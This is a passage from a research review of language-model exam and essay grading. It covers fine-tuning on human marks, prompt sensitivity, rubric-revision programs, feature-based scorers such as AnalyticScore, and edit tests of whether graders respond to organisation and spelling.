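Training on both exams reduced the average error by about two-thirds in computer vision and by more than half in machine learning. The five models' errors differed widely before training but were similar afterward, as with the Qwen models in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Training on both exams also worked slightly better on average than training only on the exam being marked, which gave errors of 1.90 and 3.54. A department could therefore pool its marked exams with another's without losing accuracy, at least when the exams are this similar.

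The untrained models were weak, though, which makes the improvement look larger. The human marks for the computer-vision exam had a standard deviation of 8.0. If they roughly followed a bell curve, giving every student the average mark would produce an error of about 6 marks, hardly worse than the untrained models' 5.54. Llama did worse. Its marks were more than 5 marks too low on average, and their standard deviation was only 2.1, so it barely distinguished between students. After training on both exams, the models' marks had a standard deviation of 7.3 to 7.5, so they were spread almost as widely as the human marks.

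### The third-grader test

Comparing an error of 1.87 with a human gap of 2.83 is also slightly unfair to people. The model's error is its distance from the average of two marks, and averaging cancels out some of the graders' mistakes. If graders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a third person as accurate as the first two would have an average error of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 87 percent, of the gap between them. That would be about 2.45 marks in computer vision and 4.49 in machine learning, and the trained models still had smaller errors in both subjects.

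Habibullah and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the model with each grader separately. For student $i$, with human marks $G_{1,i}$ and $G_{2,i}$ and the model's mark $AI_i$, they calculate

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|AI_i - G_{1,i}| + |AI_i - G_{2,i}|\right) - |G_{1,i} - G_{2,i}|.$$

Suppose the two human graders give a student 24 and 28, and the model gives 27. The model is 3 marks from one grader and 1 from the other, an average of 2, while the graders are 4 marks apart. So $d_i = 2 - 4 = -2$, which means the model is closer to the graders, on average, than they are to each other. If the model had given 20, its average distance would have been 6 and $d_i$ would have been +2. If both graders had given 26 and the model 27, $d_i$ would have been +1.

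A third human grader of the same quality should have an average $d$ of about zero over many students. The researchers count a model as better than a human grader only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval is below zero. Before training, all five models were worse on both exams. After training on both exams, all five were better in machine learning, with averages from −0.94 to −1.13. Four were better in computer vision, and Llama was level with a human grader. Some of the computer-vision results are close to the cutoff. For example, Gemma's interval ends at −0.02.

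Any mark between the two human marks gets the same $d_i$. In the example, 25 would have scored −2, as 27 did. The test therefore rewards a grader for staying near the middle of the human marks, and these models had learned to predict the average of two marks. Staying near the middle is useful in a grader, but the test can't show that the model is right when both people are wrong.

### What carried over to the other exam

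Models trained on only one exam also improved on the other. On the machine learning exam, the average error fell from 7.95 to 5.36 after training on the computer vision exam. On the computer vision exam, it fell from 5.54 to 3.57 after training on the machine learning exam. Both improvements were a little over half as large as those from training on the tested exam itself.

The gains differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma's error in machine learning rose slightly, from 4.66 to 4.79, the one exception Habibullah and colleagues report. They explain that Gemma started with the lowest error and had the least room to improve. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen barely improved, although it started with an error almost two marks higher than Gemma's. More than half of the average gain in machine learning came from Llama, which started with by far the largest error.

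The models learned more than to mark higher or lower. Without training, they tended to give too few marks in computer vision and too many in machine learning, so if training on computer vision had only made them more generous, they would have become worse at grading machine learning. They may have learned to use more of the scale, or to judge how many marks to deduct for a mistake in code, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

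Even so, a model trained on another exam's marks would usually be a slightly worse grader than a person. The average errors after transfer, 5.36 and 3.57, are both larger than the gap between two human graders. The two exams also involve the same kind of code, almost the same prompt and students at the same university, so in the terms of the 2013 contest, this is closer to a test on new questions than on a new subject. Habibullah and colleagues used only one random split of the students and trained each version once, so a different split might change the results for individual models.

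### An instruction to withhold partial credit

Habibullah and colleagues normally told the model to be a strict but fair teaching assistant. They replaced this prompt with three sentences saying that it was a harsh assistant, should award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and should never give partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. On the computer-vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 untrained open-weight models above 8 marks, about three times the gap between human graders. Llama 3.1 8B gave all 570 students a zero, and Mistral-Small gave a zero to nearly all of them.

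The higher error came from the prompt's two rules about marks, not its harsh tone. Mistral-Small's error was 5.62 when the prompt called the assistant harsh but left out the rules, and 25.05 when it called the assistant fair but kept them. Each rule made grading worse, and the ban on partial credit by itself made Llama and Mistral-Small stop grading.

A model that followed these rules would have to disagree with people who had given partial credit, so some of the measured error could come from following the rules. But that can't explain the worst cases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0 out of 12 to an answer that both human graders had given full marks, even though the marks it awarded to parts of the answer in its explanation added up to 10. This kind of contradiction appeared in 20 percent of the zeros that the model gave on that question.

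They also tried to fix the problem with better prompting. Scoring each rubric line separately got only one of four models to mark reasonably again, and Llama gave zeros line by line instead. Another method had the model mark the work under both the harsh and the normal prompt, then reconcile the two sets of marks in a third step. This worked, but mostly by restoring the marks from the normal prompt, and it cost three times as much.

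Fine-tuning worked much better. Before training, the harsh sentences raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's error from 4.06 to 23.81, but after training on both exams its error was 1.89 with the normal prompt and 1.85 with the harsh one. Across the five trained models, both exams and three harsh prompts, the error never rose by more than 0.32 marks. A prompt that asked for leniency had more effect on one of these models, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen, raising its error in machine learning from 3.45 to 5.26, just above the gap between human graders.

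The trained models had learned from marks that included partial credit, and they kept giving it when the prompt told them not to. This stability protects students from a carelessly worded prompt, but it also means that an instructor who wanted to stop giving partial credit couldn't do it by changing the prompt.

On the machine-learning exam, the harsh prompt made ten of the 17 untrained models worse. The other seven improved, because most had been too generous with the normal prompt and the harsh prompt offset this. Qwen3-Coder 30B's error fell from 11.12 to 5.58 on this exam, but rose from 4.50 to 14.91 on the computer-vision exam. A department that tested the harsh prompt only on the machine-learning exam might therefore have adopted it for both.

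### Commercial models without training

Some commercial models matched the trained ones without fine-tuning. The table gives the commercial models' errors over all students in each exam, so the human gaps differ slightly from those for the test students alone. The third-grader column is the average $d$ for the computer-vision exam with the normal prompt.

| Grader | Vision exam, normal prompt | Third-grader result | Vision exam, harsh prompt | Machine-learning exam, normal prompt |
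|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 | – | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 | 2.75 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 | 4.43 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 | 5.17 | 4.37 |
| Gap between two people | 2.61 | – | – | 5.13 |

On the computer-vision exam, both Gemini models did better than a human grader by the third-grader test. GPT-5.5 could not be distinguished from a human grader, since its interval included zero, and Claude Opus 5 did worse, mostly because it marked too low. On the machine-learning exam, all four models had errors smaller than the gap between two human graders.

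These results suggest that a model doesn't need human-scored answers to learn how people apply the criteria. The Gemini models had only the question, the rubric, a reference solution and marking guidance, and they came about as close to the human marks as the small trained models did. For these exams, the written material seems to have contained most of what a capable model needed. Training still helps a department that wants to run a small model on its own computers, or one whose instructors will edit the prompt. The commercial models all kept grading under the harsh prompt, but it raised GPT-5.5's error in computer vision well above the human gap.

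Habibullah and colleagues didn't test whether either kind of grader gave marks for the right parts of a student's work. The commercial models wrote a rationale for each mark, while the best trained models returned only a score and any bonus. Training the small models to break down their marks by task, using breakdowns written by Gemini 3 Flash, raised the average error in machine learning from 3.41 to 4.15.

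## Alternatives: clearer rubrics and scores built from separate features

The Gemini models did well on the computer-vision exam with the help of a reference solution and a breakdown of the marks. Many items come with just a short rubric, and making it longer doesn't always help.

Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, found that detailed grading criteria helped on one dataset and hurt on another. For six questions from an operating-systems course in Hong Kong, they gave an OpenAI model either the standard answer alone or the standard answer with detailed criteria. The criteria reduced the model's average error on four questions, made no difference on one and increased the error on another. On six computer-science questions from Mohler, an older dataset, a detailed rubric increased the error on five. For one of these, the correlation between the model's scores and the human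 scores fell from 0.69 to 0.03.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions. The operating-systems questions have several steps and often involve running code, while one Mohler question asks only what role a prototype program plays in problem solving, which a model can grade without much guidance. But who wrote the rubrics may also matter. Teaching assistants wrote the operating-systems criteria and followed them when they scored the answers. The Mohler collection has no criteria, so a language model wrote some, using the standard answers and a few scored examples. The model's rules for awarding points may have had little to do with how the original graders awarded them.

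### Revising a rubric from its errors

Disagreements between a model and expert graders can show which rules need work. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, automated the search for them. Their program, CARO, repeats these steps for up to six rounds:

1. GPT-4o-mini scores a batch of answers that experts have already scored, and writes out its reasoning.
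2. The program counts each kind of error, such as a 1 for an answer that the experts scored 2.
3. For each of the four commonest kinds, the model receives examples of the error, together with borderline answers that it scored correctly, and proposes a cause.
4. The model writes a rule to fix that error. Its prompt also lists the other common errors, so that the fix doesn't make them worse.
5. The program tests the revised prompts on scored answers and keeps four for the next round.

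After the last round, CARO picks the prompt that agrees best with the experts on a separate set of answers.

One of the tasks asks elementary students how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full explanation has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, the light reflects off it, the reflected light enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. An answer with one or two of these steps should get a 2, and an answer with no accurate steps a 1. With the original rubric, the model scored 24 answers as 1 instead of 2 because they left out steps. CARO added a rule to give a 2 for at least one correct step. That reduced these errors to 4, but the model now scored 9 answers as 2 instead of 1. A later rule, that vague statements about seeing don't count as a step, reduced those 9 errors to 5. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55, although the model still got almost none of the 3s right.

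One or two steps already earned a 2 on the scale, so the first new rule added little information about how the experts scored. It mostly got the model to apply the scale as written, as people who favour better rubrics would expect.

Chu and colleagues compared CARO with the original rubrics and with GradeOpt, an earlier program from several of the same researchers. GradeOpt pools all the errors into one round of feedback. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which isn't comparable with the QWKs in other studies.

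| Answers | Original rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 yes/no criteria | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Teachers on mathematics teaching, 8 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement over the original rubrics came from revising them at all, which GradeOpt already did. Accuracy also overstates some of these results. On one physics criterion, CARO raised accuracy from 15 to 90 percent, but kappa stayed at about zero. The revised rubric had apparently led the model to favor the more common verdict, without helping it identify which answers met the criterion.

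An expert can also explain the rubric directly. In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes questions about whatever is unclear in a rubric or a scored answer. The program, GradeHITL, sends the expert the questions linked to the model's least confident scores, and another model answers the rest. GradeHITL discards explanations that don't lead to correct scores and uses the others to revise the rubric.

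On six questions for mathematics teachers, the average QWK was 0.555 with the original rubric, 0.740 with GradeOpt and 0.765 with GradeHITL. GradeHITL did slightly worse than GradeOpt on one question and no better on another. Each question had only about 46 test answers, so the small difference between the two methods could be chance. The explanations helped only when a separately trained model chose which ones to use. When they were chosen at random, the average fell to 0.717, below GradeOpt's.

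Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on the same answers, about 180 per question. Its QWK was 0 on five of the six questions, so it probably gave nearly every answer the most common score. With so few answers, revising the rubric clearly worked better than training this encoder. Training other models can still work at this scale, since Wang and Gayed got good results by training GPT-3.5 on 480 essays.

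Rubric revision also learns from human scores, so it can overfit. CARO chooses its final prompt using between 20 and 43 answers per task, and picking the best of many prompts on so few answers favours prompts that did well by chance. Its rules can also be too specific to the answers that led to them. One rule for the teachers' answers gives a 0 to generic praise, such as "good number sense", if it comes without evidence. A model could easily apply that rule by penalising the phrase itself, much like the keyword rules that Mixtral wrote in Wu and colleagues' experiment. But an instructor can at least read a rule like this and delete it.

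These results support part of the case for training. The revised rubrics improved because the programs had scored answers to learn from. But what the programs learned could be expressed as written rules, so the model's weights didn't need to change.

### Examples, specialist prompts and several models

Including a dozen scored essays in the prompt can make a large difference to a recent model's scoring. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 score 450 essays from ASAP 2.0, with and without 12 examples, two for each score.

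They also tried a multi-agent grader, which splits the job among four prompts. Three of them each score one aspect (content, structure or language) and include instructions to ignore the others. The fourth combines the three scores under fixed rules. If any score is a 1, the final score must be 1, and if any is a 2, the final score can't be higher than 3. The last three columns count the essays that each grader scored correctly with the examples.

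| Grader | QWK, rubric only | QWK, with 12 essays | Essays scored 1 | Essays scored 4 | Essays scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.566 | 0.717 | 14 of 30 | 63 of 103 | 8 of 26 |
| Four prompts | 0.592 | 0.745 | 22 of 30 | 59 of 103 | 8 of 26 |

The examples raised QWK by about 0.15 for both graders, while splitting the grading across four prompts added only about 0.03. With examples, the four-prompt grader matched the human score exactly on 14 more of the 450 essays than the other grader, but it needed four times as many model calls. It was much better at finding the weakest essays, as expected, since its rules let a single low score pull down the result. Those rules can't help with strong essays, and both graders often gave a 3 or 4 to essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

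The best result matches the published human-human agreement for this collection and is slightly below the published results for fine-tuned models. The published figures come from other samples of essays. Idowu and Almasoud also used only one set of 12 examples, and a different set might do better or worse. Essay length may explain some of the gain, since it predicts human scores well on these essays, and examples at every score level show a model roughly how long a 2 or a 5 tends to be.

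Averaging the scores of several models is another option, but OpRaise's results suggest that it helps little when the models make similar errors. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Weidmann and others in which an ensemble wasn't enough by itself, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results.

Baumartz and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one human in a group of graders without lowering agreement within the group. They tried 15 open-weight models with various prompts on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. For 91 of 103 criteria, the best combination of model and prompt kept agreement at least as high as before. This result is for single models replacing a person, so it provides little evidence about averaging several models.

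The 91 is also easy to overinterpret. Each task had about 50 combinations or more, so the best one may have come first partly by luck. Some of the human graders also barely agreed with each other, which left little agreement for a model to reduce. On whether answers about energy-saving "nudges" reached a clear conclusion, their agreement was 0.035 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

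### AnalyticScore

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to meet their four principles for a scorer that people can inspect. It uses human scores only in its last step. First, GPT-4.1 reads only the students' answers and lists 15 statements that students make. For the doghouse item, these might include "black makes the doghouse warmer" and "the jar with the black lid got hottest". For the item about Rose's character, it lists 30 statements, because graders score the trait and the evidence separately.

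A smaller model then compares each answer with each statement. It assigns a 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, a 1 if it does so partly and a 0 if it doesn't. The model repeats each comparison until one label has come up three times.

Finally, an ordinal logistic regression learns from the human scores how much each label should count. It adds up the weights that apply to an answer:

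$$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements, and $f(r,c_i)$ is the label that answer $r$ received for statement $c_i$. The score depends on which cut-points the total $\eta$ passes, and the regression learns the cut-points along with the weights. With 15 statements and three labels, it learns 45 weights and two or three cut-points, far fewer parameters than even LoRA trains.

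Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full paraphrase of the statement about warmth is worth 1.2, a full paraphrase of the statement about the jar is worth 1.8, and the cut-points are 0.8 and 2.4. The black-doghouse answer totals 1.2, so it gets a 1. If the student had mentioned the jar and the model had missed it, a person could correct that label, which would raise the total to 3.0 and the score to 2.

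Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on the ten ASAP short-answer items. The table compares its QWK with that of GPT-4.1 and two fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1's prompt included the rubric and ten scored answers per score level. The Llama model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which received the rubric with each answer.

| Item | Two people | AnalyticScore | Prompted GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned Llama |
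|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, science | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2, science | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3, reading | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 4, reading | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 5, science | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6, science | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 7, reading (Rose) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 8, reading | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
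| 9, reading | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10, science | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

AnalyticScore beat the prompted GPT-4.1 on eight items, including the one about Rose, where it led by 0.27. Some of that advantage comes from having more human scores, since its regression was trained on the whole training set and GPT-4.1 was given only 30 or 40 scored answers per item. The fine-tuned models are a fairer comparison because they used the same training set. Scoring through readable statements put AnalyticScore 0.06 below the best of them on average, with a smaller gap in science than in reading.

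Much of AnalyticScore's accuracy depends on recognising a statement in a student's own words. Kim and colleagues also gave its statements to an older method that looks for them by matching phrases and comparing sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and that method averaged only 0.56. When Llama 3.1 did the labelling without fine-tuning, AnalyticScore's average fell to 0.58. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 10,000 labels from a stronger model brought the average back to 0.71, so training helped here too, and it required no further human scores.

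To check the labels, seven people compared 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas. GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, and its QWK with the majority human label was 0.89 in science and about 0.72 for informational texts, but only about 0.53 for literature. In science, it was poor at identifying partial paraphrases, with an F1 of about 0.2. Half-stated ideas also caused most of the trouble for the prompted graders in Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' study. AnalyticScore doesn't remove that difficulty, but it lets a person see which idea the model missed.

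The statements also may not match the rubric. They come from what students wrote, and the regression gives weight to any that help predict the score, including ones that good students happen to make but that deserve no credit. Kim and colleagues had no access to the test makers' design decisions, so they couldn't check the statements against what each item was supposed to test, but a teacher who knows the item could check them by reading 15 sentences.

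### The Duolingo English Test

AnalyticScore needs a new list of statements for each question. A language test can instead measure qualities that matter in any answer, such as coherence and range of vocabulary, as the Duolingo English Test does. Its makers also limit how much any one model can affect the result. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the makers' 2026 report, each feature that comes from a language model counts towards only one part of the score.

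For example, the 0-to-6 rating from Duolingo's fine-tuned coherence model can change only the coherence part of the score. Suppose coherence made up a quarter of the writing score and this rating made up half of coherence, all on the same scale. If the model rated an answer two points too low, the writing score would fall by a quarter of a point. If a single model scored the whole answer, the same error would lower the score by the full two points.

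The design determines where each rating is used but not what influences it. If the coherence model gave lower ratings to answers with bad grammar, grammar would count twice, once directly and once through the coherence rating. This is a real possibility, since Huang and colleagues found that untuned models barely separate grammar from vocabulary. Duolingo could test for it by adding grammatical mistakes to answers and checking whether the coherence ratings change.

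The design still relies on training. Duolingo says its scoring models learn from thousands of expert-rated samples. However, the test does not have one model learn the final score directly.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a scorer for spoken English that is not fitted to human scores at all. It combines measurements of speech timing with a language model's overall judgement of a learner's conversation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.818 with the consensus of trained raters, higher than 81 percent of the individual raters achieved. But scores can correlate well with human ones and still be consistently too high or too low, so a testing programme would probably still need some human scores to decide where each level begins.

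### Scored answers, agreement and the cost of a new item

The next table lists these methods alongside fine-tuning. Its agreement figures can be compared only between the two rows for ASAP 2.0 essays and between the two rows for ASAP short answers.

| Method | Human-scored answers | Agreement | What a new item needs | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with examples | 12 in all | QWK 0.72, ASAP 2.0 essays | A rubric, perhaps new examples | Rubric and examples |
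| Four prompts with examples | 12 in all | QWK 0.75, ASAP 2.0 essays | The same, with four model calls per essay | Also separate scores for content, structure and language |
| CARO | About 160 to 350 per task | Cohen's kappa 0.56 | New scored answers and about $2 of model use | Every rule in the rubric |
| AnalyticScore | ASAP training set | QWK 0.72, ASAP short answers | New scored answers and a new list of statements | Statements, labels and weights |
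| Fine-tuned Llama | ASAP training set | QWK 0.78, ASAP short answers | New scored answers and a training run | The rubric, but not how the model uses it |

For most of these methods, adding a new item mainly takes people's time. CARO's $2 is trivial compared with the work of scoring 200 answers, which would take almost seven hours at two minutes each. A teacher with one class and a new question can't do that and would have to rely on a good rubric and a few examples. Duolingo's features describe writing in general, so a new question presumably adds little work. Fine-tuning doesn't always require new human scores either, since Sun and colleagues' trained models could score new questions from those questions' rubrics.

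A testing programme that already has thousands of scored answers can choose between a fine-tuned model and a scorer whose results a student could challenge statement by statement. On the ASAP short answers, the second scorer's QWK is 0.06 lower than that of the best fine-tuned model. That model is itself 0.10 below human-human agreement, so neither scorer is accurate enough to make appeals unnecessary.

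Rubric revision still hasn't been compared with fine-tuning on the same scored answers, which would be the most useful comparison. Chu and colleagues revised the rubrics that GPT-4o-mini used but didn't fine-tune the model, so we can't tell from their results whether the scored answers contained something that CARO's rules left out.

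## Does a trained grader apply the criteria human graders apply?

Anyone can read AnalyticScore's statements and weights, but a fine-tuned model's weights have no labels such as "grammar" or "organisation", so researchers have to work out indirectly which criteria it applies. Wu and colleagues did this for Mixtral by comparing the rubrics it wrote with human ones, but Mixtral had not been trained to score.

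Most essay rubrics include organisation. To test whether a trained grader applies this criterion, a researcher can prompt the model to explain its score and check whether the explanation mentions organisation. This is easy, but an explanation can mention organisation even if organisation had no effect on the score. A researcher can also check whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an essay, differ between well-organised and badly organised essays. If they do, the activations contain information about organisation, but the score may not depend on it.

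Changing the essay gives stronger evidence. If a researcher changes only the order of the sentences and the score falls, sentence order affects the score. Few edits change only one thing, though. The most direct method is to alter the model's activations while it scores the essay. This shows what the score depends on inside the model, but only if the researcher knows what those activations represent.

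### Eight edits to learners' essays

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, come closest to testing trained graders directly. They compared five rubrics for writing in English, including those for IELTS and TOEFL, and found that all five covered accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation. They then made eight edited versions of each test essay.

Four of the edits changed the accuracy of the language: one corrected all the errors, and the others misspelled words, broke subject-verb agreement or swapped words within sentences. Another edit made the language more complex, and another made it simpler. The last two shuffled the sentences, either within each paragraph or across the whole essay. GPT-4 Turbo made the corrections and the two changes in complexity, and simple programs made the other edits. The misspelling program changed 30 percent of the words in half of the sentences.

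The essays came from ELLIPSE, which Kucia and colleagues also used, and TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 TOEFL essays that people had rated low, medium or high. The trained graders were the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For TOEFL11 these output a probability for each rating, which Wang and colleagues converted to a score from 1 to 5:

$$s = 1\,p_{\text{low}} + 3\,p_{\text{medium}} + 5\,p_{\text{high}}.$$

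The table shows the average change in score on TOEFL11 after each edit. If an edit moves a grader from being certain of "medium" to being evenly split between "medium" and "low", the score falls by one point. The prompted models received the rubric and gave a score from 1 to 5 directly.

| Edit | BERT, trained | RoBERTa, trained | DeBERTa, trained | GPT-3.5, prompted | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
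| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 |
| Words misspelt | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement broken | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Words swapped within sentences | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| Language made more complex | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 |
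| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 |

The trained encoders' scores moved in the expected direction after every edit to accuracy or complexity, often by more than the prompted models' scores did. But shuffling all of an essay's sentences lowered BERT's score by only 0.01 points, while misspelling some of its words lowered it by 0.92. Shuffling the whole essay lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than half as much as misspelling did. The only fairly large drop from shuffling for a trained encoder was RoBERTa's 0.19 after shuffling within paragraphs. This is odd, because shuffling the whole essay disrupts it more but lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.02.

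The results for ELLIPSE were similar. Shuffling the whole essay lowered the encoders' scores by 0.02 to 0.10 points and the prompted GPT-3.5's by 0.18. But the encoders agreed with human graders much more closely, with QWKs of 0.68 to 0.72 compared with 0.40 for GPT-3.5. On both collections, the models that agreed best with human graders lowered their scores least after an edit that damages something the rubric rewards.

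The simplified TOEFL11 essays were about a standard deviation shorter than the originals, so the 0.69 drop in BERT's scores may be partly due to length. GPT-4 also scored essays it had rewritten itself, which could favour the more complex versions. Neither problem affects the shuffled essays, which contain exactly the same sentences as the originals.

The encoders probably got these results because they could predict the training essays' scores without learning about sentence order. Learners misspell words and put them in the wrong order, so the training data includes lower-scoring essays with these mistakes, but no student hands in an essay with its sentences in random order. Some essays are badly organised, but they tend to have other faults too, and a model can predict their low scores from those.

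### GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 50 and 800 essays. Training on 100 essays raised its agreement with human scores (QWK) from 0.41 to 0.59 on TOEFL11 and from 0.40 to 0.63 on ELLIPSE. Agreement nearly levelled off at 400 essays for TOEFL11 and 200 for ELLIPSE, where it was about as high as BERT's had been after training on thousands.

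The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still gave lower scores to shuffled essays. On ELLIPSE, most of the drops were between about 0.1 and 0.2 points, much as they had been before training. Wang and colleagues describe this sensitivity as consistent, though the drop disappeared at one of the five training sizes. A grader can therefore stay sensitive to organisation after fine-tuning. Two models trained on the same human scores can agree with human graders about equally well and still respond differently to shuffled sentences, so we can't tell from agreement alone which of them takes organisation into account.

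Fine-tuning didn't make GPT-3.5 respond more strongly to shuffling either, though it greatly raised the model's agreement with human graders. Wang and colleagues think the prompted models agreed poorly with people mainly because they were too strict, and that training on scored essays corrected this. If so, GPT-3.5 mostly learned how high or low to score, which is close to what Rangel and Davalos concluded about newer models.

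GPT-3.5 may differ from BERT here because it was trained on fewer essays. It learned from at most 800, while the encoders had 9,900 from TOEFL11. More training might make GPT-3.5 less sensitive to sentence order as it learned other features that predicted the scores well enough. Repeating the test with GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on all 9,900 essays would show whether the difference comes from the starting model or the amount of training.

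No people scored the edited essays, so the experiment compares the model graders with the rubric rather than with human graders. Human graders might take off very little for some of the shuffled essays. One student in ELLIPSE writes about saving up to open a shop that sells shoes and clothes, and in the shuffled version the student explains a lifelong passion for shoes before mentioning what the shop will sell. The essay is only a few sentences long and was already loosely organised, so a human grader might barely lower its score. People may also give organisation less weight than the rubric suggests, in which case a trained grader that hardly responds to it could be copying them accurately. A few hundred human scores for shuffled essays would show how much people penalise poor organisation.

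Wang and colleagues also didn't test content, because changing what an essay says inevitably changes its language. Their results therefore can't show whether a trained grader would refuse credit for a false claim like "heated water loses kinetic energy", the kind of judgement that matters most for short science answers.

### Edit tests on newer systems

GPT-3.5 and BERT are old models. A more recent edit test of a different kind of grader gives a more encouraging result. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system built at the testing company Acuity Insights. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends arguing over how to run a group project, and write what the people involved should do. GPT-5 models check the answer for specified features, such as ways of resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human scores then turns those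 features into a score from 1 to 5.

The test measures personal and professional skills, so spelling shouldn't affect the score. Walsh and Ivan replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random in 545 answers. With 30 percent of the characters affected, the text was barely legible, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 50 percent it fell to 1.70. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers paired answers with the wrong question, while padding answers with a summary of the scenario had no effect on the average.

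One edit, adding a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental, did raise the average score, from 3.11 to 3.28. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained most. It is debatable whether this is a mistake. The sentence describes behaviour that the test rewards, but a student could memorise it and use it in every answer.

These results show that a system can learn from human scores and still be insensitive to things its rubric excludes. But the developers trained only the regression, not the language model, and people had chosen the features in advance, as in the other scorers built from separate parts. A model fine-tuned to produce the score directly could behave differently.

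Prompted models don't always pass edit tests either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 500 conversations about health, each with one scoring criterion. For each conversation, Mistral 7B wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged both. The judge often failed to respond to the difference, though some of the failures may come from ambiguous criteria or badly written responses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than BERT on shuffled essays, but that still isn't enough reason to treat an untrained model as a standard for following a rubric.

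### Why a plausible reason may be the wrong one

A model's explanation of a score may not show what the model counted, even though asking for one looks like an easier way to find out. If the model gives the score first, it writes the explanation with that score already in the text, and the explanation only has to be a likely continuation. A model that gave an essay a 2 because of its spelling could write a convincing paragraph about weak organisation, since essays that get a 2 usually have weak organisation too.

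When a model writes its explanation before the score, the explanation can affect the score but doesn't have to. The essay is still in the model's input, so the score can depend on something in the essay that isn't in the explanation.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's explanation of its score can leave out a lot. They had GPT-4 score 200 original essays and an edited version of each, then write feedback on both. Three linguistics students read the two pieces of feedback without seeing the essays and tried to tell which one belonged to the edited version. By majority vote, they chose correctly for all 25 pairs in which the edit made the language more complex and for 17 of the 25 in which it added misspellings. For the 25 pairs in which the edit shuffled all the sentences, they chose correctly for only five and wrongly for two, and couldn't decide on the other 18.

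Yet GPT-4 gave the shuffled essays lower scores on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that its feedback on the original essays already contained so much advice about organisation that its feedback on the shuffled ones looked much the same. That advice may have been fair, but a reader couldn't tell from it what had changed.

A more direct way to check a grader's reasons is to delete the evidence it cites. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using transcripts of mathematics lessons that trained observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They asked prompted models to list the ten sentences that most influenced the rating, then removed these one at a time and had the models score the transcript again. If those sentences had driven the rating, removing them should have changed it.

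For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and similar encoders and used SHAP to find the sentences that most affected the encoders' scores. SHAP estimates how much a sentence changes the score, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the other sentences. Removing the sentences found with SHAP typically changed scores more than removing those the prompted models had listed. The sentences found for the encoders also affected the prompted models' scores, while those the prompted models had listed had limited and inconsistent effects.

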